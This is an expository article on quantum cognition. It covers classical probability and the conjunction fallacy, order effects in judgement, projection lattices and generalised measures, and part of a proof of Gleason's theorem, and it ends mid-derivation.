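# Quantum probability as a model of human judgement

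## Classical probability and the judgements that depart from it

Quantum cognition is a branch of mathematical psychology that models human judgement with the rules quantum mechanics uses to assign probabilities to events, but "without the physics", as Huang, Epping and colleagues (2025) put it in *An overview of the quantum cognition research programme*. In ordinary probability theory an event is a set of possibilities, whereas in quantum probability theory it is a subspace of a vector space, such as a line or plane through the origin. The quantum theory relaxes a few specific rules of ordinary probability, and psychologists became interested in it because people's judgements seem to break some of those same rules.

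None of this is a claim about what happens in neurons. Busemeyer, Pothos and colleagues (2011) write in *A Quantum Theoretical Explanation for Probability Judgment Errors* that they are "not claiming the brain to be a quantum computer", and they leave the neural basis of their models to later research. Other researchers do argue that quantum physics matters to how the brain works, but Pothos and Busemeyer (2022) note in *Quantum Cognition* that other scientists heatedly contest this hypothesis and that no current model of quantum cognition relies on it. Tull and Ozawa (2026) observe in *Quantum-like Cognition in Process Theories* that a quantum-like pattern of judgement could even emerge from an entirely classical system, such as a neural network.

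The idea is about thirty years old. Diederik Aerts, a physicist in Brussels, and S. Aerts published one of the first papers in 1995. In *Quantum theory and human perception of the macro-world* (2014), Diederik Aerts traces his interest to the late 1970s and a puzzle in the foundations of physics. Robert Bordley, the mathematician Andrei Khrennikov and a group around the physicist Harald Atmanspacher followed between 1998 and 2002. Psychologists took up the idea later. *Quantum dynamics of human decision-making* (Busemeyer, Wang and Townsend, 2006) compared a quantum model of decisions with an established classical one, and Jerome Busemeyer, Emmanuel Pothos, Peter Bruza and their collaborators then developed the approach into a research field. A 2025 review by Huang and colleagues covers applications in memory, perception, similarity and causal inference as well as probability judgement.

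The founders do not all agree on what the mathematics describes. Busemeyer and Pothos use the central vector in a model to represent a person's beliefs. Aerts, Sassoli de Bianchi and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Human Decision-making*, take it to describe the concept or situation that the person is judging, and treat the person as part of the context that acts on it.

### Kolmogorov's axioms and what follows from them

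Ordinary probability theory has had a standard form since 1933, when the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov published a short monograph in German. In the English edition, Kolmogorov (1950), in *Foundations of the Theory of Probability*, starts from a set E of elementary events, which later writers call the sample space, and a collection of subsets of E, which he calls random events. For two tosses of a coin the elementary events are HH, HT, TH and TT, and the event "the same face twice" is the subset {HH, TT}. He then lays down five axioms for the elementary theory:

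1. The events form a field: the union, intersection and difference of two events are also events.
2. E itself is an event.
3. Every event A has a non-negative number P(A), its probability.
4. P(E) = 1.
5. If A and B have no element in common, then P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

Events of this kind form a Boolean algebra, with intersection as "and", union as "or" and complement as "not". Kolmogorov defines the conditional probability of B given A as P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A), if P(A) is above zero.

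Now take any two events A and B. Each element of B lies either inside A or outside it, so B splits into two pieces that do not overlap, and by the fifth axiom

P(B) = P(A and B) + P(not-A and B).

The last term cannot be negative. Hence P(A and B) ≤ P(B), a property that mathematicians call monotonicity and psychologists call the conjunction rule. Substituting the definition of conditional probability into the same line gives the law of total probability:

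P(B) = P(A) × P(B | A) + P(not-A) × P(B | not-A).

The right-hand side is a weighted average, so P(B) must lie between P(B | A) and P(B | not-A), whatever the weights are. A third consequence is that one joint distribution (four numbers, for two yes-no questions) serves for both orders of asking, because the intersection of A with B is the same set as the intersection of B with A. The distribution does not record which question came first.

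Busemeyer, Franco and Pothos (2018), in *Quantum Probability Explanations for Probability Judgment 'Errors'*, trace the law of total probability to the distributive law of Boolean algebra, which splits B in two by equating "B and (A or not-A)" with "(B and A) or (B and not-A)". The distributive law seems obvious for sets, but it does not always hold for subspaces.

### A conjunction judged likelier than its part

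The best-known violation of the conjunction rule comes from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. For *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), they gave 142 undergraduates at the University of British Columbia a sketch of a fictitious woman named Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply as a student about discrimination and social justice, and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. The students had to tick the more probable of two statements: "Linda is a bank teller" and "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement". Eighty-five per cent ticked the second. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so no probability measure on sets can make the second statement more probable than the first. Tversky and Kahneman named this error the conjunction fallacy.

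Tversky and Kahneman tested whether the students had taken "bank teller" to mean "bank teller and not a feminist", in which case they made no error. When 119 other students rated each statement on a nine-point scale, which gives no particular reason for the narrow reading, 82 per cent still rated the conjunction higher. With the wording "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", the figure fell to 57 per cent of 75 students, and Tversky and Kahneman suspect that some of those students took "whether or not" as a hint of feminism. Of 60 students who could win $10 by betting on one of the two statements, 56 per cent bet on the conjunction. Among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36 per cent committed the fallacy.

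The size of the effect depends a good deal on the wording and the audience, and misreading may well account for part of the original 85 per cent. But misreading is a poor explanation of the doctors' rankings. Internists ranked the possible symptoms of a patient with blood clots in the lung by likelihood. Over five problems of this type, an average of 91 per cent ranked a typical symptom together with an untypical one above the untypical one alone. When asked afterwards how they had understood the list, 60 out of 62 chose the reading in which the patient could have other symptoms too.

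Tversky and Kahneman propose that people judge probability by resemblance. Linda resembles a feminist bank teller more than she resembles a bank teller, and the average rankings for probability and for resemblance correlated at 0.98. They also note that the conjunction rule holds in several non-standard calculi of uncertainty, including belief functions and possibility theory, which give up the additivity required by the fifth axiom. Relaxing additivity while still treating events as sets therefore does not allow the Linda judgements.

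### Answers that change with the question before them

In the Linda problem, people state or rank probabilities. Other experiments test the law of total probability and the assumption of a joint distribution that does not depend on order. In these, people answer questions, and the probability of each answer is the share of people who give it.

Opinion polls provide the plainest example of order effects. In 1997 Gallup asked Americans whether Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy and whether Al Gore was, reversing the order for half the sample, and the shares of yes answers differed between the halves. Busemeyer and Wang (2015), in *What Is Quantum Cognition, and How Is It Applied to Psychology?*, state the classical assumption at issue as an axiom of commutativity, under which the order in which one considers two propositions does not matter. If every respondent had held two settled opinions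 and simply reported them, each combination of answers should have been equally common in both halves, apart from sampling error.

The standard example of a departure from the law of total probability is an experiment on faces that James Townsend and colleagues introduced in 2000. They published only significance tests. With narrow faces, 38 of their 138 participants departed significantly from the law, and with wide faces 34 did, where chance alone would produce about seven in each case. Busemeyer, Wang and Lambert-Mogiliansky ran a new version with 26 students to obtain the actual proportions, and reported it in *Empirical comparison of Markov and quantum models of decision making* (2009).

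The cover story described two peoples on a distant planet, the usually friendly Adoks and the usually hostile Lorks. On each trial a student saw a man's face. Half of the 34 faces were narrow with thick lips, and these belonged to a Lork 60 per cent of the time; the other half were wide with thin lips and belonged to an Adok 60 per cent of the time. Attacking was the correct response to 70 per cent of Lorks and 30 per cent of Adoks. The students knew these tendencies only in words, without the percentages, and got feedback after every trial. On some trials a student first classed the face as Adok ("good") or Lork ("bad") and then chose to attack or withdraw. On other trials the student only chose an action.

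With narrow faces, students who classed first said "good" on 17 per cent of trials and went on to attack in 41 per cent of those. They said "bad" on 83 per cent and attacked in 63 per cent of those. By the law of total probability the overall rate of attack is

0.17 × 0.41 + 0.83 × 0.63 = 0.59.

When the same students only had to act, they attacked on 69% of trials. The difference was in this direction for 20 of the 26 students, and a t-test on the individual differences gave p = 0.018. The law held fairly well for wide faces. The table compares these results with those of a larger replication, *Interference effects of categorization on decision making* (Wang and Busemeyer, 2016).

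| Experiment and type of face | Said "good" | Attacked after "good" | Attacked after "bad" | Attacked overall, classing first | Attacked when only acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, mostly bad (narrow) | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| 2009, mostly good (wide) | 0.84 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| 2016, mostly bad | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| 2016, mostly good | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.42 |

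The 0.69 is odd more because it exceeds both 0.41 and 0.63 than because it differs from 0.59. A weighted average of 0.41 and 0.63 cannot exceed 0.63, even if every student classed every narrow face as bad. The result therefore can't be explained by supposing that students who only act also class the face silently, and a little differently from those who must say so aloud, because that would change only the weights. Nor did classing a face give the students any information. Attacking a narrow face was rewarded with probability 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54, whatever the student had just called it.

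These results call for caution because the sample was small and the trials on which students only acted all came in the last block, on the second day, so practice could have played a part. But Busemeyer and colleagues saw no systematic trend across the earlier blocks, and a general drift towards attacking should have raised the figure for wide faces too. A replication with 169 participants again found a gap for the mostly bad faces, but it was 0.04 (p = 0.027) instead of 0.10. This time the rate of attack without classing was 0.59, almost the same as the 0.58 for attack after "bad". The failure of the law therefore seems to have replicated, though its most puzzling feature barely did. Wang and Busemeyer also found large differences between individuals. For the mostly good faces the average gap was close to zero, yet more participants departed widely from the law, in one direction or the other,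 than chance would explain.

### What "non-Kolmogorovian" means

Researchers in the field call data like these non-Kolmogorovian, which can sound like a stronger claim than it is. Kolmogorov's axioms relate probabilities within one space of events, and he ties each space to a repeatable set-up, or "complex of conditions". Acting immediately and acting after categorizing a face are different set-ups, so each can have its own probability space, and the data then violate none of the axioms.

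A contradiction requires two more assumptions. The first is that the events in all the conditions are subsets of a single sample space. Busemeyer, Franco and Pothos call this the hidden assumption of compatibility. Psychologically, it means that a person uses a common set of features to think about both questions, such as one about Linda's job and one about her politics. The second is that answering a question reports something about the person without changing it. Calling the data non-Kolmogorovian means claiming that no model satisfying both assumptions can reproduce all of them.

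Many models in psychology make both assumptions implicitly. One example that Wang and Busemeyer discuss is signal detection theory, in which each face is a point in a perceptual space. The person divides that space into one pair of regions for the categories and another pair for the actions. If the "attack" region stays the same whether or not the person also has to categorize the face, the law of total probability follows.

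Aerts and colleagues challenge the second assumption by comparing two survey questions. Suppose that 21 people in 100 say they smoke. Each person either smoked or did not before being asked, so the probability of 0.21 reflects only the pollster's ignorance. Now suppose that 31 in 100 say they favour nuclear energy. Some of these people probably had no opinion until they were asked. Aerts and colleagues conclude that probabilities of the second kind cannot be Kolmogorovian, but this does not follow, because Kolmogorov's axioms do not depend on where the uncertainty comes from. His own first example is a coin toss, and a coin does not show heads before it is tossed either. The nuclear example does make it plausible that people form some answers on the spot and that forming one changes how they answer next. This casts doubt on the second assumption but leaves open classical models in which answering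 changes the person's state. Tull and Ozawa prove that such models can fit essentially any data from questions asked in sequence.

Using a separate probability space for each condition would also preserve the classical axioms, but it would not explain how behaviour in one condition relates to behaviour in another. Quantum models use a single state of belief for all conditions and represent events as subspaces of a vector space instead of subsets of a sample space.

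## Events as subspaces and probability measures on them

The plane is a simple vector space that shows how an event can be a subspace. A vector in the plane is an arrow from the origin to a point (x, y). A subspace is a nonempty set of vectors that contains every sum and every multiple of its members. The plane has three kinds: the origin alone, any line through the origin, and the whole plane. In a small model of the Linda problem, one line stands for the answer "Linda is a bank teller" and another for "Linda is a feminist". A vector of length 1 represents the person's state of belief, and the closer it lies to a line, the more probable that answer is.

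### Projections

The inner product of two vectors (a, b) and (c, d) is ac + bd. The inner product of a vector with itself is its squared length, and the inner product of two vectors of length 1 is the cosine of the angle between them. Orthogonal vectors are at right angles to each other and have an inner product of zero.

A projection is the operator that moves every vector to the nearest point of a given subspace. The projection of a vector v onto the line through a vector u of length 1 is u multiplied by the inner product of u and v. For example, if u = (0.71, 0.71), which points along 45°, and v = (1, 0), which points along 0°, their inner product is 0.71, so v lands on (0.5, 0.5), which has squared length 0.5. Projecting a second time changes nothing because the vector already lies on the line, so a projection P satisfies P² = P.

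Each subspace has exactly one projection, so either can represent an event. The projection onto the whole space is the identity operator I, which leaves every vector unchanged. If P projects onto a subspace, I − P projects onto its orthogonal complement, the set of all vectors at right angles to that subspace. Psychological models often need more than two dimensions, and some use complex numbers, but these definitions still apply with small changes.

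### "And", "or" and "not" for subspaces

Two mathematicians, Birkhoff and von Neumann (1936), in *The Logic of Quantum Mechanics*, worked out how to combine such events:

- "P and Q" is the intersection of the two subspaces.
- "P or Q" is their span, the smallest subspace that contains both. It consists of every sum of a vector from P and a vector from Q.
- "Not-P" is the orthogonal complement of P.

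An event P implies an event Q, written P ≤ Q, when P's subspace lies inside Q's. For any two events P and Q, the intersection of their subspaces ("and") is the largest event that implies both, and the span ("or") is the smallest event that both imply. A collection of events in which every pair has such an "and" and "or" is called a lattice, hence the name projection lattice.

"Or" is the strangest of the three. The union of two different lines is not a subspace, because the sum of a nonzero vector on one and a nonzero vector on the other lies on neither. "P or Q" is therefore the span of P and Q, which for two different lines in the plane is the whole plane. A person can thus be certain of "P or Q" while being quite unsure of P and of Q. "And" is simpler, at least for certainty. Ozawa and Khrennikov (2022), in *Nondistributivity of human logic and violation of response replicability effect*,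 prove that a state makes "P and Q" certain exactly when it makes P and Q each certain.

Most of the familiar laws of logic still hold. Not-not-P is P, "P or not-P" is the whole space, and De Morgan's laws let us move "not" through "and" and "or" as usual. "P and Q" is the same event as "Q and P", so the lattice "and" cannot explain any effect of question order on judgements. Ozawa and Khrennikov stress that this "and" is commutative because people often describe quantum theory as non-commutative.

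The law that fails is the distributive law. Let B and F be two oblique lines in the plane, meaning that they are neither identical nor at right angles. F and not-F together span the plane, so

B and (F or not-F) = B and (the whole plane) = B.

But B meets F only at the origin, and it meets not-F only at the origin too. Hence

(B and F) or (B and not-F) = {0} or {0} = {0},

where {0} is the zero subspace, the event that never happens. With sets the two expressions would be equal. The classical proofs of the conjunction rule and the law of total probability therefore fail at their first step, the splitting of B in two.

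In Birkhoff and von Neumann's own example, A is the observation of a particle on one side of a plane, not-A is its observation on the other side, and B is its observation in a state symmetric about the plane. "B and (A or not-A)" is B, but "B and A" and "B and not-A" are both the zero subspace, because no symmetric state lies wholly on one side. Logicians who doubted classical logic had usually objected to its treatment of negation, but Birkhoff and von Neumann thought the study of mechanics pointed to the distributive law as "the weakest link in the algebra of logic".

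Part of the distributive law survives for events that lie one inside the other. If P ≤ Q, then

Q = P or (not-P and Q).

This is the orthomodular law. In three dimensions, for example, let Q be the floor of a room and P a line drawn on it. Then "not-P and Q" is the line on the floor at right angles to P, and the two lines span the floor. Birkhoff and von Neumann preferred a stronger condition, the modular law, which says that if P ≤ Q then "P or (R and Q)" equals "(P or R) and Q" for every R. Setting R to not-P gives the orthomodular law. Birkhoff and von Neumann show with a counterexample that the modular law fails in infinite-dimensional spaces, so later work on quantum logic relies on the weaker law. Models of judgement are nearly always finite-dimensional and therefore satisfy both laws.

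### Compatible questions and classical blocks

Classical logic still applies to any two events in the lattice whose projections commute, meaning that projecting onto one subspace and then the other gives the same result in either order (PQ = QP). Psychologists call the corresponding questions compatible. The projections onto the lines at 0° and 45° do not commute. Starting from (1, 0), projecting onto the 0° line and then the 45° line gives (0.5, 0.5). In the reverse order, the vector goes first to (0.5, 0.5) and then to (0.5, 0). Projections onto two different lines in the plane commute only if the lines are at right angles.

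Ozawa and Khrennikov prove that the projections P and Q commute if and only if the four events "P and Q", "P and not-Q", "not-P and Q" and "not-P and not-Q" together span the whole space. They trace the result to a remark by Birkhoff and von Neumann. If PQ = QP, then PQ is the projection onto the intersection of the subspaces of P and Q. Likewise, P(I − Q), (I − P)Q and (I − P)(I − Q) are the projections onto the other three intersections. These four products add up to I, so every vector splits into four orthogonal parts, one for each pair of answers. For the converse, suppose that the four intersections span the space. On each of them, P either leaves every vector unchanged or sends every vector to zero, and so does Q. P and Q therefore commute on each intersection, and so on the whole space.

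When P and Q commute, one can choose axes so that each lies in either P or not-P, and in either Q or not-Q. Every event built from P and Q then corresponds to a set of axes, so these events form a Boolean algebra with the axes as its sample space. If the questions about Linda's job and her politics were compatible and every combination of answers were possible, the model would need at least four dimensions, whereas two can be enough if the questions are incompatible.

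A block is a Boolean algebra of this kind that is not contained in a larger one. In the plane, every block has four events: the zero subspace, a line, the line at right angles to it, and the plane itself. Two different blocks in the plane share only the zero subspace and the plane, but in three dimensions they can share more. For example, turning the two horizontal axes by 30° around the vertical axis gives a different block, but the vertical line and the horizontal plane belong to both the old block and the new one. The whole projection lattice is made up of overlapping classical blocks, and it departs from classical logic only when one combines events from different blocks.

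### Probability measures on the lattice

Probabilities on this lattice have to satisfy a weaker version of Kolmogorov's axioms. A generalised probability measure μ gives every projection a number from 0 to 1 such that

1. μ(I) = 1, and
2. μ(P + Q) = μ(P) + μ(Q) whenever P and Q are orthogonal.

In an infinite-dimensional space, the second condition must also cover infinite sequences of mutually orthogonal projections. *A Proposal to Extend Expected Utility in a Quantum Probabilistic Framework* (Aerts, Haven and Sozzo, 2016) uses this definition in a theory of economic decisions in which people do not know the odds.

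Orthogonal projections always commute, so the second condition applies only to events in the same block. Within each block, μ is an ordinary Kolmogorov measure. μ connects the blocks by assigning each projection a single number, however many blocks contain it. This assumption is called noncontextuality. In psychology, it is the empirical claim that the probability of a person giving a certain answer does not depend on the alternatives listed beside it.

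A state vector ψ of length 1 yields a measure of this kind through the Born rule, which physicists named after Max Born:

μ(P) = the squared length of Pψ.

The rule satisfies the second condition because of Pythagoras' theorem. If P and Q are orthogonal, Pψ and Qψ are at right angles, so the squared length of their sum is the sum of their squared lengths. In the plane, the probability of a line is cos²θ, where θ is the angle between the line and the state. If the state is at 0°, the line at 45° has a probability of 0.5.

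A state represented by a single vector is called pure. Averaging the measures of several vectors, with weights that sum to 1, gives a mixed state. A density operator ρ represents both kinds. For a pure state it is the projection onto the line through ψ, and for a mixed state it is the weighted average of such projections. The Born rule takes the form μ(P) = Tr(ρP), where the trace Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries of a matrix. Gleason's theorem, which the next section explains, shows that in three or more dimensions no other measures exist.

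Suppose that the line at 0° means "yes" to some survey question and the line at 90° means "no". A sample in which everyone is in the pure state at 45° will split evenly between the two answers. So will a sample in a mixed state, with half the people at 0° and half at 90°. This question alone therefore cannot distinguish universal indecision from an even split between settled opinions. A second question with an answer at 45° can, because everyone in the first sample would give that answer but only half of the second would. No question can distinguish the second sample from an even mixture of people at 45° and 135°, because the two mixtures have the same density operator and so give the same probability for every projection. Blutner and beim Graben (2014), in *Descriptive and Foundational Aspects of Quantum Cognition*, use pure states to model risk, where a person knows the odds, and mixed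 states to model ignorance of the odds.

### Two classical rules that fail

Every Kolmogorov measure obeys the rule of inclusion and exclusion:

μ(A or B) + μ(A and B) = μ(A) + μ(B).

The classical rule P(A or B) + P(A and B) = P(A) + P(B) can fail for subspaces. In a plane, let A be the line at 0° and B the line at 45°, with the state at 0°. Then A has probability 1 and B has probability 0.5. "A or B" is the whole plane, with probability 1, and "A and B" is the zero subspace, with probability 0. The left side of the rule is therefore 1, while the right side is 1.5.

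Lines close together can depart much further from classical probability. If line A is at +10°, line B is at −10° and the state is at 90°, the state is 80° from each line, so A and B each have probability cos²80° = 0.03. Classically, "A or B" could then have a probability of at most 0.06, but the two lines span the plane, so "A or B" has probability 1. Not-A and not-B each have probability 0.97, so classically "not-A and not-B" would have a probability of at least 0.94. In the quantum model it is the zero subspace, which has probability 0.

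Whether inclusion-exclusion fails depends on the state as well as the lattice. An even mixture of all directions in the plane gives every line a probability of 0.5, so the rule holds for any two different lines, because 1 + 0 = 0.5 + 0.5. In n dimensions, the same mixture gives each event a probability equal to the dimension of its subspace divided by n. Birkhoff and von Neumann noticed that inclusion-exclusion holds for dimensions and connected this with probability. The rule can therefore fail only when the state gives some directions more weight than others.

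### Why the lattice "and" cannot produce the conjunction fallacy

The conjunction rule still holds, although much of classical probability does not, because every generalised probability measure is monotone: if P ≤ Q, then μ(P) ≤ μ(Q).

To see why, suppose that P's subspace lies inside Q's. Projecting onto P gives a vector that is already in Q, so a further projection onto Q leaves it unchanged, and QP = P. Projecting onto Q first removes only components at right angles to Q, and these are also at right angles to P, so PQ = P. Now consider the difference Q − P. Its square is

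(Q − P)² = Q² − QP − PQ + P² = Q − P − P + P = Q − P.

Q − P is therefore a projection. (A projection must also be symmetric, and the difference of two symmetric operators is symmetric.) It is orthogonal to P, because P(Q − P) = P − P = 0. Q is thus P plus an orthogonal remainder, as the orthomodular law says. By the second condition on measures,

μ(Q) = μ(P) + μ(Q − P) ≥ μ(P).

The intersection of B and F lies inside B, so "B and F" can never be more probable than B. The same argument shows that "B or F" can never be less probable than B. Both results follow from the definition of a measure, without the Born rule. Birkhoff and von Neumann built this connection between containment and probability into their logic by treating "P implies Q" as equivalent to the statement that P is never more probable than Q in any collection of systems.

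The lattice "and" fits the Linda problem worse than the classical one does. If B and F are oblique lines, their intersection is the zero subspace, so "bank teller and feminist" has probability zero in every state. In one set of estimates that Blutner and beim Graben discuss, people gave a probability of 0.38 that Linda is a bank teller and 0.51 that she is a feminist bank teller. No choice of lines and state can reproduce those two numbers if "and" means intersection.

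The conjunction rule thus still holds when the distributive law is dropped but additivity is kept for orthogonal events, just as it holds for sets when additivity is relaxed. Since the lattice and the measure alone cannot produce the conjunction fallacy, quantum models of it add a different operation, "B and then F" or "F and then B", in which the person considers the two descriptions in turn.

### Reasons for using the lattice in psychology

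Most modellers adopt the projection lattice because models built on it fit data. Khrennikov (2023), in *Open Systems, Quantum Probability, and Logic for Quantum-like Modeling*, concedes that nobody has derived quantum probability from basic principles of cognition. He also recalls the physicist Anton Zeilinger asking why the right formalism should be precisely that of quantum mechanics rather than some generalisation of it. Blutner and beim Graben warn that quantum models add parameters that modellers can fit to data without explaining anything, and they look for a reason why judgement would have this structure.

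The argument starts from an example by the mathematicians David Foulis and Charles Randall. A firefly wanders around a closed box with two frosted windows. Through the front window an observer can see whether a flash comes from the left or the right half of the box, and through the side window whether it comes from the near or the far half. Nobody can look through both windows at once. The possible results at the front are "left", "right" and "dark", and at the side they are "near", "far" and "dark". Each set of results generates a Boolean algebra of eight events. The two algebras share four events, which are "dark", "lit", the impossible event and the certain event. Joining the algebras at these shared events gives a lattice of twelve events.

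This lattice violates the distributive law. "Near or far" means that the firefly is lit, so "left and (near or far)" is the same event as "left". But no single look can establish both "left" and "near", so the lattice contains no separate event for "left and near". The only event that implies both is the impossible one, and the same holds for "left" and "far". "(Left and near) or (left and far)" is therefore impossible, as with the oblique lines.

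In the psychological version, each window is a perspective a person can take on something, and each perspective is classical by itself. Blutner and beim Graben propose that limits on a person's capacity prevent the perspectives from merging into one finer picture. They connect this with Herbert Simon's idea of bounded rationality, on which people make decisions with limited time, memory and attention. The number of probabilities in a full classical model does grow quickly as questions are added. A joint distribution for ten yes-no questions requires 1,023 separate numbers.

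Watching for longer does not always help. Suppose the firefly flies in a circle at constant speed and flashes twice per lap. From the front, the flashes alternate between left and right wherever the firefly started, so the observer never learns whether it began in the near or the far half. If it flashes four times per lap, two successive flashes identify the quarter of the box it started in, and the two perspectives become compatible. On this account, whether questions are compatible depends on how finely a person can sample the information, so we would expect people with more time or capacity to judge more classically. The argument is attractive because it offers a cause for incompatibility that an experimenter could vary.

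However, the argument does not justify quantum probability. The firefly is always in one definite place, and every generalised measure on the twelve events comes from an ordinary distribution over five situations (the four quarters of the box and darkness). In one such distribution, left-right and near-far are independent whenever the firefly is lit. Limited perspectives can thus explain why some conjunctions are missing from a person's repertoire of events, but not, by themselves, why the probabilities should depart from Kolmogorov's theory, as the experiments on judgement seem to require.

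There is also a gap between the lattice of the box and the lattice of subspaces. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quantum Logic and Probability Theory*, an orthomodular lattice without additional assumptions is "not very" close to the projection lattice. Blutner and beim Graben try to close the gap with a theorem by the physicist Constantin Piron, which gives conditions under which an orthomodular lattice is the lattice of a generalised Hilbert space. Every event must be built from atoms, the smallest possible events, and no event may lie strictly between an event and the result of adding an atom to it (the covering law). The lattice must also be irreducible, meaning that it cannot be split into independent factors, and contain at least four mutually orthogonal atoms.

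The firefly lattice does not meet all these conditions. It appears to be reducible, although Blutner and beim Graben state that it is irreducible. Every event in it splits into a part in which the firefly is dark and a part in which it is lit, and by Birkhoff and von Neumann's criterion a lattice with an event that splits all the others in this way is reducible. The lattice also does not have more than three mutually orthogonal atoms. Blutner and beim Graben can still draw its twelve events as lines and planes in three-dimensional space, but they acknowledge that the lattice does not determine the angle between the "left" line and the "near" line. In a model of judgement, this angle is the parameter that most needs explaining, because it helps determine how large the effects are.

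Overlapping perspectives do not even guarantee the orthomodular law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that simple set-ups with fully classical interpretations can violate it. One is a box with three chambers and three windows, where each window shows only two of the chambers. Seeing a light in the first, second and third chambers are pairwise exclusive events, but no window shows all three chambers. One could consistently assign a probability of 0.5 to each chamber, with each window always showing a light in one of its two chambers. The three probabilities would then sum to 1.5, which neither classical nor quantum probability allows for mutually exclusive events. Zeilinger's question is therefore a reasonable one, because if limited perspectives are the reason for leaving classical probability, they could lead to a theory more general than quantum theory.

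### Is human logic nondistributive?

Ozawa and Khrennikov go further and propose that quantum logic is one of the tools people actually reason with. They conjecture that the brain has a special system for processing information by quantum logic. They also associate it with fast, heuristic thinking, though they call this "merely an association at present". Khrennikov adds that people follow the distributive law in some contexts and violate it in others.

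The main support for the proposal comes from order effects. Wang and Busemeyer use projections that do not commute to model a pair of questions whose answers depend on which is asked first, and by the theorem on commuting projections, such projections violate the distributive law. This inference is valid for the model, but it supports a conclusion about human reasoning only if the model is right and the lattice operations correspond to what people do when they combine statements with "and" and "or". The second assumption is doubtful because the lattice "and" gives the wrong answer for Linda. Blutner and beim Graben themselves use the sequential "and then" in their models, and they see deep problems in logics that apply the symmetric "and" to projections that do not commute.

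Birkhoff and von Neumann left open a similar question in physics, about what the "and" and "or" of two propositions could mean experimentally. When two measurements are compatible, observers can make both and combine the readings by ordinary logic, but for incompatible measurements there is in general no such procedure. For the same reason, it is hard to say what a psychologist should ask a person to find out whether they accept the intersection of B and F. If the lattice describes only which answers people can give together, we can infer little from its nondistributive structure about how they reason. Someone whose answers fit oblique lines might still agree, if asked, that every bank teller is either a feminist or not.

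No experiment seems to have tested the distributive law on people directly. Ozawa and Khrennikov propose an indirect test based on response replicability: a person who answers question A, then B, then A again gives the same answer to A both times, and likewise with A and B exchanged. They prove that, for a given state of belief, replicability holds exactly when the distributive law does, provided that each answer changes the state by projection (the Lüders rule). Without this assumption, a failure of replicability could mean either that the law fails or that answers change beliefs in some other way. By 2023 researchers had run one experiment of this kind, and others disputed its design and interpretation.

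No one appears to have tested the orthomodular law or the covering law on people. The rule experimenters have tested most thoroughly is monotonicity, which holds for both the lattice and ordinary sets. People break it whenever they judge a conjunction more probable than one of its parts. A quantum model can accommodate those judgements only if the "and" people use differs from the "and" of the lattice.

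## What Gleason's theorem says and how it is proved

Every density operator yields a generalised probability measure through the Born rule. In the late 1940s the American mathematician George Mackey began to wonder whether any other measures exist, and Andrew Gleason answered the question in 1957. In *Measures on the Closed Subspaces of a Hilbert Space* (reprinted 1975), Gleason states Mackey's problem as finding every function that gives each closed subspace a non-negative number and adds over mutually orthogonal subspaces. (In a finite-dimensional space all subspaces are closed.) In terms of probabilities, Gleason's theorem is as follows.

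Let H be a real or complex Hilbert space of dimension 3 or more. If its dimension is infinite, let it also be separable, which means that it has a countable orthonormal basis. Then for every generalised probability measure μ on the projections of H there is exactly one density operator ρ such that

μ(P) = Tr(ρP) for every projection P.

The theorem does not assume that μ is continuous. Nothing in the definition explicitly prevents a measure from giving one line a probability of 0 and a line very close to it a probability of 1, but the theorem shows that this cannot happen. It also shows that a few numbers determine the probability of every line. In three-dimensional real space five are enough, as Hrushovski and Pitowsky note in *Generalizations of Kochen and Specker's Theorem and the Effectiveness of Gleason's Theorem*. Suppose the three axes have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. These are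 the diagonal entries of ρ, and two of them determine the third because they sum to 1. If the line halfway between the first two axes has probability 0.6, the entry of ρ that links those axes must be 0.6 − (0.5 + 0.3)/2 = 0.2. The halfway lines for the other two pairs of axes give the remaining entries, and ρ then determines the probability of every other line.

The theorem's premises are noncontextuality and additivity over orthogonal projections. Zhang (2026), in *Summing to Uncertainty*, uses two rules to show that neither premise implies the other. One rule gives a subspace the square of its share of the dimensions, so in the plane every line gets 0.25 and the whole plane gets 1. This rule is noncontextual but not additive. The other rule gives each of N listed answers a probability of 1/N. These probabilities are additive within any one list, but the same answer gets 1/2 in a list of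 two and 1/3 in a list of three.

### Frame functions

Gleason worked with single vectors instead of subspaces. A frame is an orthonormal basis, a full set of mutually orthogonal vectors of length 1. A frame function f assigns a real number to every vector of length 1, so that the numbers assigned to the vectors in any frame add up to the same total, called the weight of f.

A generalised probability measure gives a frame function f of weight 1, where f(u) is the probability of the line through u. Conversely, a non-negative frame function of weight 1 gives a measure. The probability of a subspace is the sum of the values of f over an orthonormal basis of it. Landsman (2017), in *Quantum mechanics on a finite-dimensional Hilbert space*, shows that the choice of basis makes no difference. Adding the same vectors from the subspace's orthogonal complement completes any two such bases to frames.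 The values of f sum to 1 over each frame, so their sums over the two bases are equal.

A frame function f is regular if there is a self-adjoint operator A (in a real space, a symmetric matrix) such that f(u) is the inner product of u with Au for every unit vector u. The Born rule for lines has this form, with ρ in place of A. So Mackey's question becomes whether every frame function with values between 0 and 1 is regular. If it is, then A is positive because f is non-negative, and A has trace 1 when f has weight 1, so A is a density operator.

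### Why three dimensions make the difference

In the plane, each vector belongs to only one frame, apart from changes of sign, so the value of f at 20° fixes only its value at 110°. In three dimensions, a vertical vector forms a frame with any perpendicular pair of horizontal vectors, and each horizontal vector belongs to infinitely many other frames. The value of f at one vector therefore constrains its values all over the sphere.

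A special case shows how strong these constraints are. Suppose a measure assigns probability 1 to one line in three-dimensional real space. This line meets the unit sphere at two points, one of which we will call the north pole. The following argument comes from an elementary proof by Cooke, Keane and Moran (1985), which Karmstrand, Landgren and colleagues (2017) work through in *Gleasons sats*.

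Every point on the equator has probability 0, because it shares a frame with the pole. Now take a point q in the northern hemisphere and the great circle on which q is the northernmost point. This circle crosses the equator at a point perpendicular to q. Any two perpendicular points on the circle have the same total probability as any other such pair, since the same third vector completes both frames. So if r and s are perpendicular points on the circle,

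f(q) + 0 = f(r) + f(s),

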